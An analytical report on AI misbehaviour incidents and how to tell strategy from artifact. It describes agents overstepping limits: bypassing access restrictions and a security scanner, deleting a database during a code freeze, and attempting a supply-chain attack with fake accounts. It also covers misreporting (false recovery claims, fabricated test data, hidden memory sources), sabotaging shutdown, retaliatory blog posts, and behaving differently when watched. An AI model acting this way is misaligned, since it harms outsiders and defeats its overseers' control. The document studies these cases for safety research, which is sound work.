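A similar episode had begun in August 2025, when some users of Anthropic's models started reporting worse answers. Many of them suspected that the company was saving money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problems solely to infrastructure bugs and stated that the company never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

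One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to InfoQ (2025), it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting, caused errors when the model chose its next token. The third, a hidden compiler fault, affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

Some of these faults were easier to recognise than others. According to notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which few people would mistake for laziness. A misrouted request just gave the user a worse answer, with no such sign of a fault.

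The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. According to a summary of *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Google's cloud service the share of requests affected was below 0.0004%. One engineer could have had poor responses all week while a colleague using the same model through Google noticed nothing, and each could have doubted the other's account. Repeating a prompt would not have settled the disagreement, because the prompt would probably have gone to the same kind of server again.

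As in 2026, the company's tests missed the problem, and users' reports led the company to find it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The users who complained were again right that something was wrong, but the money-saving motive they suspected had nothing to do with any of the three bugs.

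### The theory that GPT-4 took a winter break

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, writing shorter code and refusing to complete tasks. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. If so, the model could have been imitating those people without wanting a rest itself.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, the same coding prompt with different dates in its instructions. The answers were about 5% shorter with a December date than with a May date, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, and Lynch found the difference statistically significant. Wccftech reported the result under the headline *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*.

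Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, repeated the test and found no significant difference. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he also objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the bell curve that Lynch's statistical method assumed. Neither point refutes the theory, because a test with too few answers could easily miss a 5% difference, and the bell-curve assumption matters less when there are many answers.

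But even a real difference of 5% would not explain the complaints. An answer can be 5% shorter and still complete, whereas people were describing unfinished code and outright refusals. The timing doesn't fit either, because Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* traces the complaints to the weeks after an OpenAI event on 6 November, when the model had no December date to react to.

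OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said it was not intentional, but did not give a cause. A change in the model was a more ordinary possible explanation than the season. CIO Dive points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had already found that GPT-4's behaviour changed over time and in some cases got significantly worse. Lynch's test could not detect such a change because it gave one model two different dates, while users were comparing the model they had in December with the earlier one they remembered.

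## Incidents in which agents acted against instructions

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, shortly after he rejected its pull request. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He could point to the post as evidence, whereas users who complained about Claude Code that spring first had to show that something was wrong. However, he did not know whether the agent had written the post on its own or a person had told it to.

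### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on their computers and across the internet. Its pull request offered a small speed improvement, for an issue that the maintainers had set aside to teach newcomers. Matplotlib also requires any new contribution to involve a person who understands the change, so Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information, added some invented details and published the result. It later apologised.

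In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh at first thought it "more than likely" that no human had ordered the attack, because people often start these agents and leave them alone for days. Willison (2026) similarly described the agent as autonomous enough to answer the rejection with a link to its own post. Contrary to the first of the four predictions, neither of these experienced programmers started by suspecting a bug. But an angry 1,100-word essay does not look like a software fault, and the obvious alternative explanation was a human author.

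Shambaugh thought he was unusually well prepared. He had tried Claude Code and followed OpenClaw, so he had already identified the author as an agent and did not fear that an obsessive person might come after him. That preparation came from experience with agents, which even a maintainer who has programmed for many years may lack.

In a second post, Shambaugh considered two explanations for the attack. A person might have asked for it, or written instructions telling the agent to retaliate. Or the behaviour might have come from the agent's personality file, which both the owner and the agent can edit. An agent whose file describes it as a helpful coding specialist with opinions might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity.

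He then obtained records of the agent's public activity, which showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The records do make it unlikely that a person did everything by hand. They are much weaker evidence that no owner ordered the attack, because a private message ordering it in the eighth hour would not appear in them. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post about the case by the security expert Bruce Schneier, similarly objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

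### What the owner disclosed

The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and published the personality file. They described the project as a social experiment and said they had sent the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not".

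After reading all this, Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It worked too fast for a person, it apologised and attacked nobody else, and the owner's account fits |
| The owner ordered or approved it | 20% | The owner is anonymous, waited six days and could have sent messages at any time |
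| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people do pose as bots |

These are his personal odds, and nobody has published the private logs that could test them.

The most ordinary explanation that fits the owner's account is that the agent played the character described in its file. The file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". The owner had also told it to blog often about its work, so a post about a rejected contribution was part of its job. After Wikipedia's editors banned another agent, it similarly wrote several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

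This explanation attributes the attack to the agent's configuration, but it doesn't rule out misalignment. The file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", and if the owner is telling the truth, nobody intended an attack. The agent published the post on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion. Because it didn't conceal the attack, this was not scheming as researchers define it.

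The owner did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file. If the owner wrote it, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless instructions, but if the agent added it while editing its own file, its aims had changed without anyone intending it. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. He asked for the file's editing history, which could show who added each line, but the owner published only the final text.

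### The Replit agent and the lost database

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to the technology investor Jason Lemkin. The system was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change it. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He believed this at first, but then tried the restore function, which worked.

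The deletion and the false statement may have had different causes. If a code freeze exists only as a sentence in the conversation, nothing in the harness enforces it. A model that loses track of that sentence, or misjudges what a command will do, can delete live data without any aim that conflicts with the user's.

The ordinary explanation for the false statement that the data couldn't be recovered is that the agent didn't know how Replit's restore function worked and guessed. Deliberate concealment is a poor explanation, because an agent trying to limit the damage to its standing would have done better to say that the data was recoverable. An observer could still invent a motive, such as discouraging Lemkin from investigating, but would need evidence for it. Ignorance would be a much weaker explanation if the agent's input turned out to contain correct information about restoring data.

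Lemkin tried the restore function and found that the agent's statement was false, but the test did not show why the agent had made it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that the attention the case received forced Replit to update its agent.

### OpenAI's model and the public pull request

OpenAI had much better access to the system it was judging. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

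One of the incidents behind the pause occurred during a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules in the contest's repository called for a public pull request. The model followed the repository's rules, after spending an hour finding a way past restrictions meant to block outside access.

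OpenAI's staff had reason to expect the model to stop and return to the user, as earlier models usually did when they met such a restriction. The company's tests before deployment had not captured the new behaviour, and many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time. After observing the model in monitored use, the company changed its view of what those tests and controls could catch.

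Earlier models had also given up on the pull request only after failing to find a way around the restriction. So they may have resolved the conflict between the two instructions in the same way but lacked the skill or persistence to act on it. An engineer who took their failure as a sign that they respected the restriction would have misunderstood them, and nothing would have corrected that misunderstanding until a more capable model arrived.

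The repository's rules provide an ordinary explanation for what the model was trying to do. Two instructions conflicted, and it followed the wrong one. The rules do not explain why it bypassed a restriction to carry out that instruction. It may have treated the blocked connection as a technical fault, since coding agents often have to work around those.

That explanation does not cover a second incident, in which the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved and tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model got around it. The model had identified the scanner as a control, but it said in its comments to the user and in its visible reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. Both incidents fit the definition of misalignment better than that of scheming.

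OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training this model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer. Forgetting could explain why the model ignored the order to use only Slack. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it hard to believe that the main problem was a model forgetting that it should not break out of its restrictions. He thinks the goal of finishing the task overrode the instructions. He adds that these models were discovered because they announced their finished work, and that a model that broke out for another reason might go unnoticed.

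The published evidence does not show how much forgetting contributed. OpenAI improved the model's memory, added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, and made long runs easier for users to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is good evidence that the monitor works, but it does not show how often the retrained model still attempted such actions. A fairer test of the forgetting explanation would be to repeat the restriction throughout a run and check whether the model still worked around it.

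OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. In August, it also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, has tried to collect such incidents systematically. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The researchers wanted screenshots and transcripts because these are better evidence than a user's description.

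| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after an AI model removed clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Reports that a second AI model scored 5 or higher out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging reports of the same event | 698 |

The first model had instructions to keep any post it was unsure about. The second, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to assume a mundane error rather than scheming when in doubt, and to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

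| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Irrelevant, clearly an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3 to 4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | An ordinary explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report is open to doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
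| 7 | Strong evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Of the 698 incidents, 74% received the lowest qualifying score and only 30 scored 7 or more. The researchers call all of them "scheming-related", a category that includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so the total is not a count of scheming incidents.

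The attack on Shambaugh was the only incident that scored 8. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside its instructions and its owner's intentions. Their claim relies on the word of an anonymous owner, and they give little weight to the combative lines in the file.

### Ordinary explanations inside the collection

The collection includes some mundane errors, even though the researchers presumed mundane error by default. For example, Google's coding tool Antigravity misinterpreted a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. The researchers themselves describe this as a misunderstanding, yet they count it among the 698 cases. They accept that lack of ability may better explain the more severe harms in the collection, and say that the difficulty of telling scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental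 problem in interpreting the data.

Some of the stranger cases may also have ordinary causes. In one, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, acted on it, and then said that the message had come from the user. The model receives a conversation as one long text with markers showing who wrote each part. If it produced a user's message by mistake and the harness fed that message back as part of the conversation, the model could later have misread its own words as the user's, which would look like forged consent. An engineer could check this in the raw log, but a screenshot might not show it.

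Other reports rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In one, an agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, then made up data that seemed to show the fix working. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The made-up data is evidence of misreporting, but the agent's explanation, like Claude's apologies to benvanik, is weak evidence of why it did so.

A report about Google's Gemini is harder to explain as a slip. The model mentioned that a user had worked with a software tool, a fact taken from stored information about him in its input. When he asked where the fact came from, the model's visible reasoning contained a plan to hide the source, and it falsely answered that it had guessed. Google's hidden instructions might have barred it from mentioning stored information, in which case the company would have been partly responsible for the concealment. Visible reasoning also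 does not always reflect what produced an answer, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out.

### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers independently applied the same scale to 52 posts. The researchers then compared nine AI models with the reviewers' consensus, which was normally the average of their two scores. They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

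kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The statistic squares each difference between scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers used that model.

This does not show that the model judged better than the experts. An average of two opinions usually varies less than either one, so it is easier to agree with. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also tends to overstate how well that model performs. The reviewers saw only the posts and did not know what had caused the behaviour, so the check measures whether people and models interpret a screenshot in the same way.

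The sample also differed from the posts that the model later scored. The researchers chose it to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, as well as posts with no sign of scheming, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts qualified. When real cases are this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. If the model wrongly gave a qualifying score to one in every 200 harmless posts, it would produce about 900 false reports, roughly as many as the total it found. A check on 52 posts is much too small to rule out an error rate that low. The presumption of mundane error should reduce false alarms, but people would need to review a random sample of the 895 reports to estimate how many remain.

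### What the 0.5% and the 4.9-fold rise measure

The 895 credible reports make up 0.5% of the 183,420 screened posts, but this share doesn't measure how often users are right when they suspect an AI system of misbehaving. The first screening deliberately let through doubtful posts, so many of these users may never have claimed that a system misbehaved. For example, a joke or a complaint about a model's quality could pass the screening without accusing the model of deception.

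A low score also does not mean that the user was wrong. A developer who correctly reported that an agent had lied, but posted no transcript, should have scored 0 under the rules. A report that scored 5 could still be a false alarm. To measure users' accuracy, researchers would need to know what each user thought had happened and what had caused it. They would also need cases that users missed and therefore never posted.

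The increase over time also needs careful interpretation. Incidents in the collection rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month (12 October to 12 November) to 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March). Over the same period, screened posts rose 1.7-fold and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Credible incidents therefore grew much faster than general discussion, and statistical tests show that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

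But these figures don't account for how much people used agents. If people had run one million agent sessions in the first month and ten million in the last, incidents would have fallen from 65 to about 32 per million sessions, even though the total rose 4.9-fold. The real numbers of sessions are unknown, but OpenClaw and several more capable models appeared during those months. An agent that can delete files also has more ways to disobey than a chatbot, and users may have become quicker to post screenshots of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more agents, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

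Counting separate events was also difficult. The researchers' software grouped five posts about Replit as one incident, and a manual review split them into five. By the review's own descriptions, four of the posts described just two events, with two posts on the deletion of a database and two on the loss of a codebase. The fifth was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion, which erased more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, matches Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A few such errors would hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the date of a post may be a poor guide to when something happened.

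### The count in July 2026

The Centre now collects incidents continuously in its Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) put the Observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double June's. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published on an anonymous website, gives the exact number as 306, up 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

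The rise in July looks less like a new surge when compared with the earlier data. The month to 12 March had 319 incidents, or about 10.0 a day, and July had about 9.9 a day. If the Centre counted the same way throughout, reports roughly halved by June and then returned to their late-winter level. A change in method could also explain the pattern.

Sources differ on the period the running total covers. 0dev reports 1,664 incidents in all by August, whereas Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. Both figures probably refer to the same total. If that total includes the original 698 incidents, the observatory added 966 between mid-March and August.

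Software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. The observatory is therefore partly a record of what developers notice, think worth reporting and post on X. It would not have learned of OpenAI's incidents from X if the company's staff had kept them private. Tests and real use can also be hard to tell apart. The Centre leaves out behaviour seen in experiments, but IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts a Claude agent's social engineering as a real incident, although it happened during a cyber test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

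There is no figure for how many times agents had a chance to disobey and did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that AI developers could supply one from their internal monitoring. A company that logs its agents' sessions could check a random sample for ignored instructions and false reports, including those that no user noticed.

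## How follow-up tests separate a strategy from an artifact

An engineer can judge an agent's behavior much better if she can rerun the agent than if she has only a screenshot. She can change one condition at a time, as Zeller did with his sorting program, and see which explanations still fit. Specialists disagree about how much of this testing researchers should do before saying that a model deceives people or tries to preserve itself.

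### The dispute over human terms

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misalignment claim more than their evidence supports. They cite Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who argued that research on scheming, like the primate language research of the 1970s, attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and used mental terms without good reason.

The same behaviour can have several causes. A model that appears to deceive may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, repeating a habit that training rewarded, such as finishing the task, or pursuing a goal of its own. Scoring choices also affect the result. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged them and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

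Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a model is acting strategically. Behavioural evidence shows how often the model does something under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect. Causal evidence shows why the model does it, which requires researchers to intervene and test rival explanations. The claim that a model "wanted" to avoid shutdown is causal, but the experiments behind such claims often record only behaviour.

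The main reply is that talking about an agent's goals is justified if it helps predict what the agent does next, which was Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer. An engineer who assumes that an agent has the goal of finishing its task will expect it to try another route when a restriction blocks the first. She can predict this without understanding the model's weights.

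Gupta and colleagues accept part of this. They would still allow words such as "deception", which help researchers see what to look for, but they want each study to define these words by something observable. They also discuss the worry that demands for more evidence delay action, as happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring a system or investigating it further, but not describing the matter as settled.

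The argument from prediction is sound only if the prediction could have failed. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move and described pursuit, conflict and fear. People think of stories about goals so easily that a story fitting the behaviour is weak evidence that the goals exist. The story has to predict something that ordinary explanations do not. The two sides ask for much the same thing here, because Gupta and colleagues count it as causal evidence when an objective still predicts a model's behaviour after experimenters change the incentives.

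### Shutdown resistance

The best-known case of this dispute began in 2025, when Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. They did so even when they were instructed in the prompt to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda then investigated the same behaviour and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found that much of it came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. An agent told to finish a task and to allow shutdown cannot do both if the shutdown comes first. Unless the prompt makes clear which has priority, an agent that disables the shutdown may simply have prioritised the wrong instruction.

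A clearer prompt would require the agent to allow the shutdown even if its work is unfinished. If a model then stops interfering, the ambiguity was probably necessary for the interference. If another model still interferes, ambiguity cannot explain its behaviour, but self-preservation is not the only remaining explanation. The model may put finishing the task above any instruction that gets in the way, and disable the shutdown for the same reason it would work around a missing password.

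It takes a different test to tell whether an agent resists shutdown to protect itself or to finish its task. An experimenter could shut the agent down after it has finished all its work, when resisting would protect the agent but not the task. She could also block the task while leaving the agent running, for example by withdrawing its access to the files. If the agent resists shutdown only when work remains, and resists losing access to the files just as hard, it is better described as trying to finish its task than as protecting itself. It would still be misaligned, because its users intended the shutdown to work.

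### What each explanation predicts

The same method can distinguish the five explanations for a false test report, because each predicts a different pattern of results when an engineer reruns the case and then changes one condition.

| Explanation | Rerun unchanged | Clarify the instruction | Remove the incentive | Replace the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness fault | Returns whenever the conditions that trigger the fault recur | Little change | Little change | Disappears |
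| Ambiguous instruction | Comes and goes as the model settles on different readings | Disappears | Little change | Little change |
| Inability | Returns at a similar rate | Little change, unless the new wording makes the task easier | Little change | Little change, unless the new tools help |
| Reward hacking | Returns where a shortcut is available | Falls, but perhaps not to zero | Falls, but may persist as a habit from training | Little change |
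| Deliberate concealment | Returns while concealment still pays | May disappear, or become harder to see | Disappears | Little change, unless it alters what people can check |

No single follow-up test is enough to separate a strategy from an artifact. If an agent falsely reports its test results, clarifying the instruction can remove the false report whether the cause was ambiguity or concealment. Removing the incentive to conceal is more informative. The programmer could tell the agent that failing tests are acceptable at this stage and that she only needs an accurate list. An agent that misread the test output would still misread it, but one that was hiding failures to get its work accepted would have no reason to keep hiding them.

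*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes an experiment with a control of this kind. Agents allocated work in a simulated company, and some had learned from private messages that their user wanted to avoid a particular colleague. Among agents running openly available models, 135 acted on this wish, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons for doing so, although nobody had told them to deceive. In one version, an agent could cite an optional meeting as an excuse for missing the colleague's meeting. When the researchers removed the wish to avoid him, agents treated the optional meeting as non-binding and did not cite it. An agent that cites the meeting only when it has something to hide is using it for a purpose, whatever is going on inside the model.

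All these comparisons are between rates, so a few clean runs are weak evidence. Thirty are much stronger, because an agent that misreports in one run out of five would give thirty honest reports in a row only about 0.1% of the time. Engineers who test agents professionally have time for thirty runs, but someone with a release due that afternoon will usually accept the first clean one.

### The attack on an outside developer

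The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could apply many of these tests to an incident it had in July 2026. Its agents were trying to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

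In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target installs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, and picked a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

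Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the behaviour, while Willison was describing the conditions that made it likely.

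There was also an innocent explanation. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have believed they were characters in the exercise. If so, correcting that factual mistake should have stopped the attack.

### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the run from a saved point. When a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the harness replaces the earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. It described real people as personas and parts of the real internet as simulated, so they first replaced that language with neutral wording. They then added as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer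 was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

Starting from each version, the researchers either let the model continue its task or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. A second AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it attacked or prepared to attack in every one of 25 runs. A model that stopped one time in ten would still attack in all 25 runs about 7% of the time. The edits may therefore have had a small effect that the experiment missed, but not the large effect we would expect if the attacks were a sincere mistake.

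The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction removed most of the attacks, whereas facts about the victim had made no measurable difference. The lack of an explicit prohibition therefore explains much of the behaviour, as ambiguity did in the shutdown tests. The three remaining attacks need another explanation, though the prohibition might have worked better in the user's own instructions than in a summary of earlier work, where the model could have treated it as one of several conflicting notes.

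The result makes it less likely that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked information about its target. The model's answers show that it could draw the right conclusion from the edits, so an inability to do so is also an unlikely explanation, but several others remain possible.

One explanation is that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the model continues regardless of what it learns about the consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but call their evidence indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

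Another possible explanation is momentum. The replay began with the attack planned and nearly under way, and a model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken. XenoSpectrum, summarising the investigations, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Making the same 16 edits before the model had chosen a victim would show how much of the result depends on timing.

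The model may also have recognised that the replay was not real. The edits described the target as real, but a model that noticed fabricated tool results would have had some reason to disregard the edits. In AISI's separate set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 concluded in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so such recognition probably explains only a small part of the attacks.

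None of these explanations requires a hidden goal. The model was pursuing the task AISI had set, using means AISI had not approved. It tried to deceive the maintainer, but AISI could read the reasoning in which the model wrote about disguising the malicious code. The case fits misalignment much better than scheming.

### Faults in the test setup

AISI's own mistakes also remain part of the explanation. AISI says it left the internet open, had no monitoring designed for the exercise, and did not tell agents to avoid manipulating people. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, so the agent could not succeed without breaking a rule. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this fault. Those attempts are not strong evidence of misalignment, because the designers had meant the agent to take that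 route.

The faulty prompts do not explain every attack, because AISI found that in some runs agents attacked outsiders even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly. Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated exercises with a specified target, the closest they came to replacing the whole setup. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its reasoning when it held back.

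| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
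| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither random sampling nor one badly written prompt therefore explains the attack in July. But every simulated exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, so in all of them, as in the original, the permitted methods had not worked. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions. The obvious next test is to repeat the exercises with a permitted method that works, which would remove the incentive to use a forbidden one.

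GPT-5.5, in the bottom row, never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited obstacles, such as a step it could not complete. It may have lacked the opportunity to attack rather than held back, as with the earlier OpenAI models that failed to get around the restriction on pull requests.

A related group of incidents had a more obvious fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four exercises in which an outside company told Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An engineer can trace this false belief to a sentence in the prompt and correct it. That might not be enough, since Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same bias towards treating targets as simulated in Mythos 5's reasoning.

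Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that different failures led to the year's incidents, but that "they weren't being monitored" was true of all of them. Monitoring is the right fix whatever the cause, so the need for it doesn't help identify the cause.

### Checking whether the agent behaves differently when watched

Most of AISI's investigation was ordinary debugging. The researchers restored a saved state, changed one input at a time, replaced the environment and counted the outcomes. A good programmer would recognise every step, but might not expect to repeat each one 25 times.

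The system may change its behavior because it is being tested. Malware analysts already deal with programs that hide their malicious behavior when they detect a test environment, but most programmers have never had to hide the purpose of a test from the code they were testing.

Two beliefs can distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its victim is simulated may attack more readily than it would attack a real one, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it thinks somebody is testing its alignment. In 89% of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replay for the same reason.

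Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever delivered an attack, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test, and the published rates are consistent with both explanations.

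To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the test, and compare what the model does. Counting how often the model suspects a test is not enough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. The company's investigators linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but the company gave little indication of how large the effect on behaviour was or which way it went.

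An engineer can run a modest version of these tests at work. In half of the runs, she tells the agent that she will rerun the test suite herself, and in the other half she says nothing. If false reports are rarer when she promises to check, concealment becomes a more likely explanation. But the promise may simply remind the agent to run the suite. She therefore needs a third set of runs in which she asks the agent to run the suite without saying that anybody will check. The results suggest that the agent is responding to being watched only if false reports are rarer with the promise than with the reminder.

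### What a model's answers about itself are worth

Asking the agent is much quicker than any of this, and the replay directly measures how well its answers predict its behaviour. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would cause harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. An engineer who questions an agent once, in her own words, gets only one of many possible answers.

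The answers are useful evidence of what the model could work out from its input, but poor evidence of what it considered while working, because the question prompts it to think about the maintainer's welfare. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. In many of the other runs, the model may have attacked without considering such harm at all.

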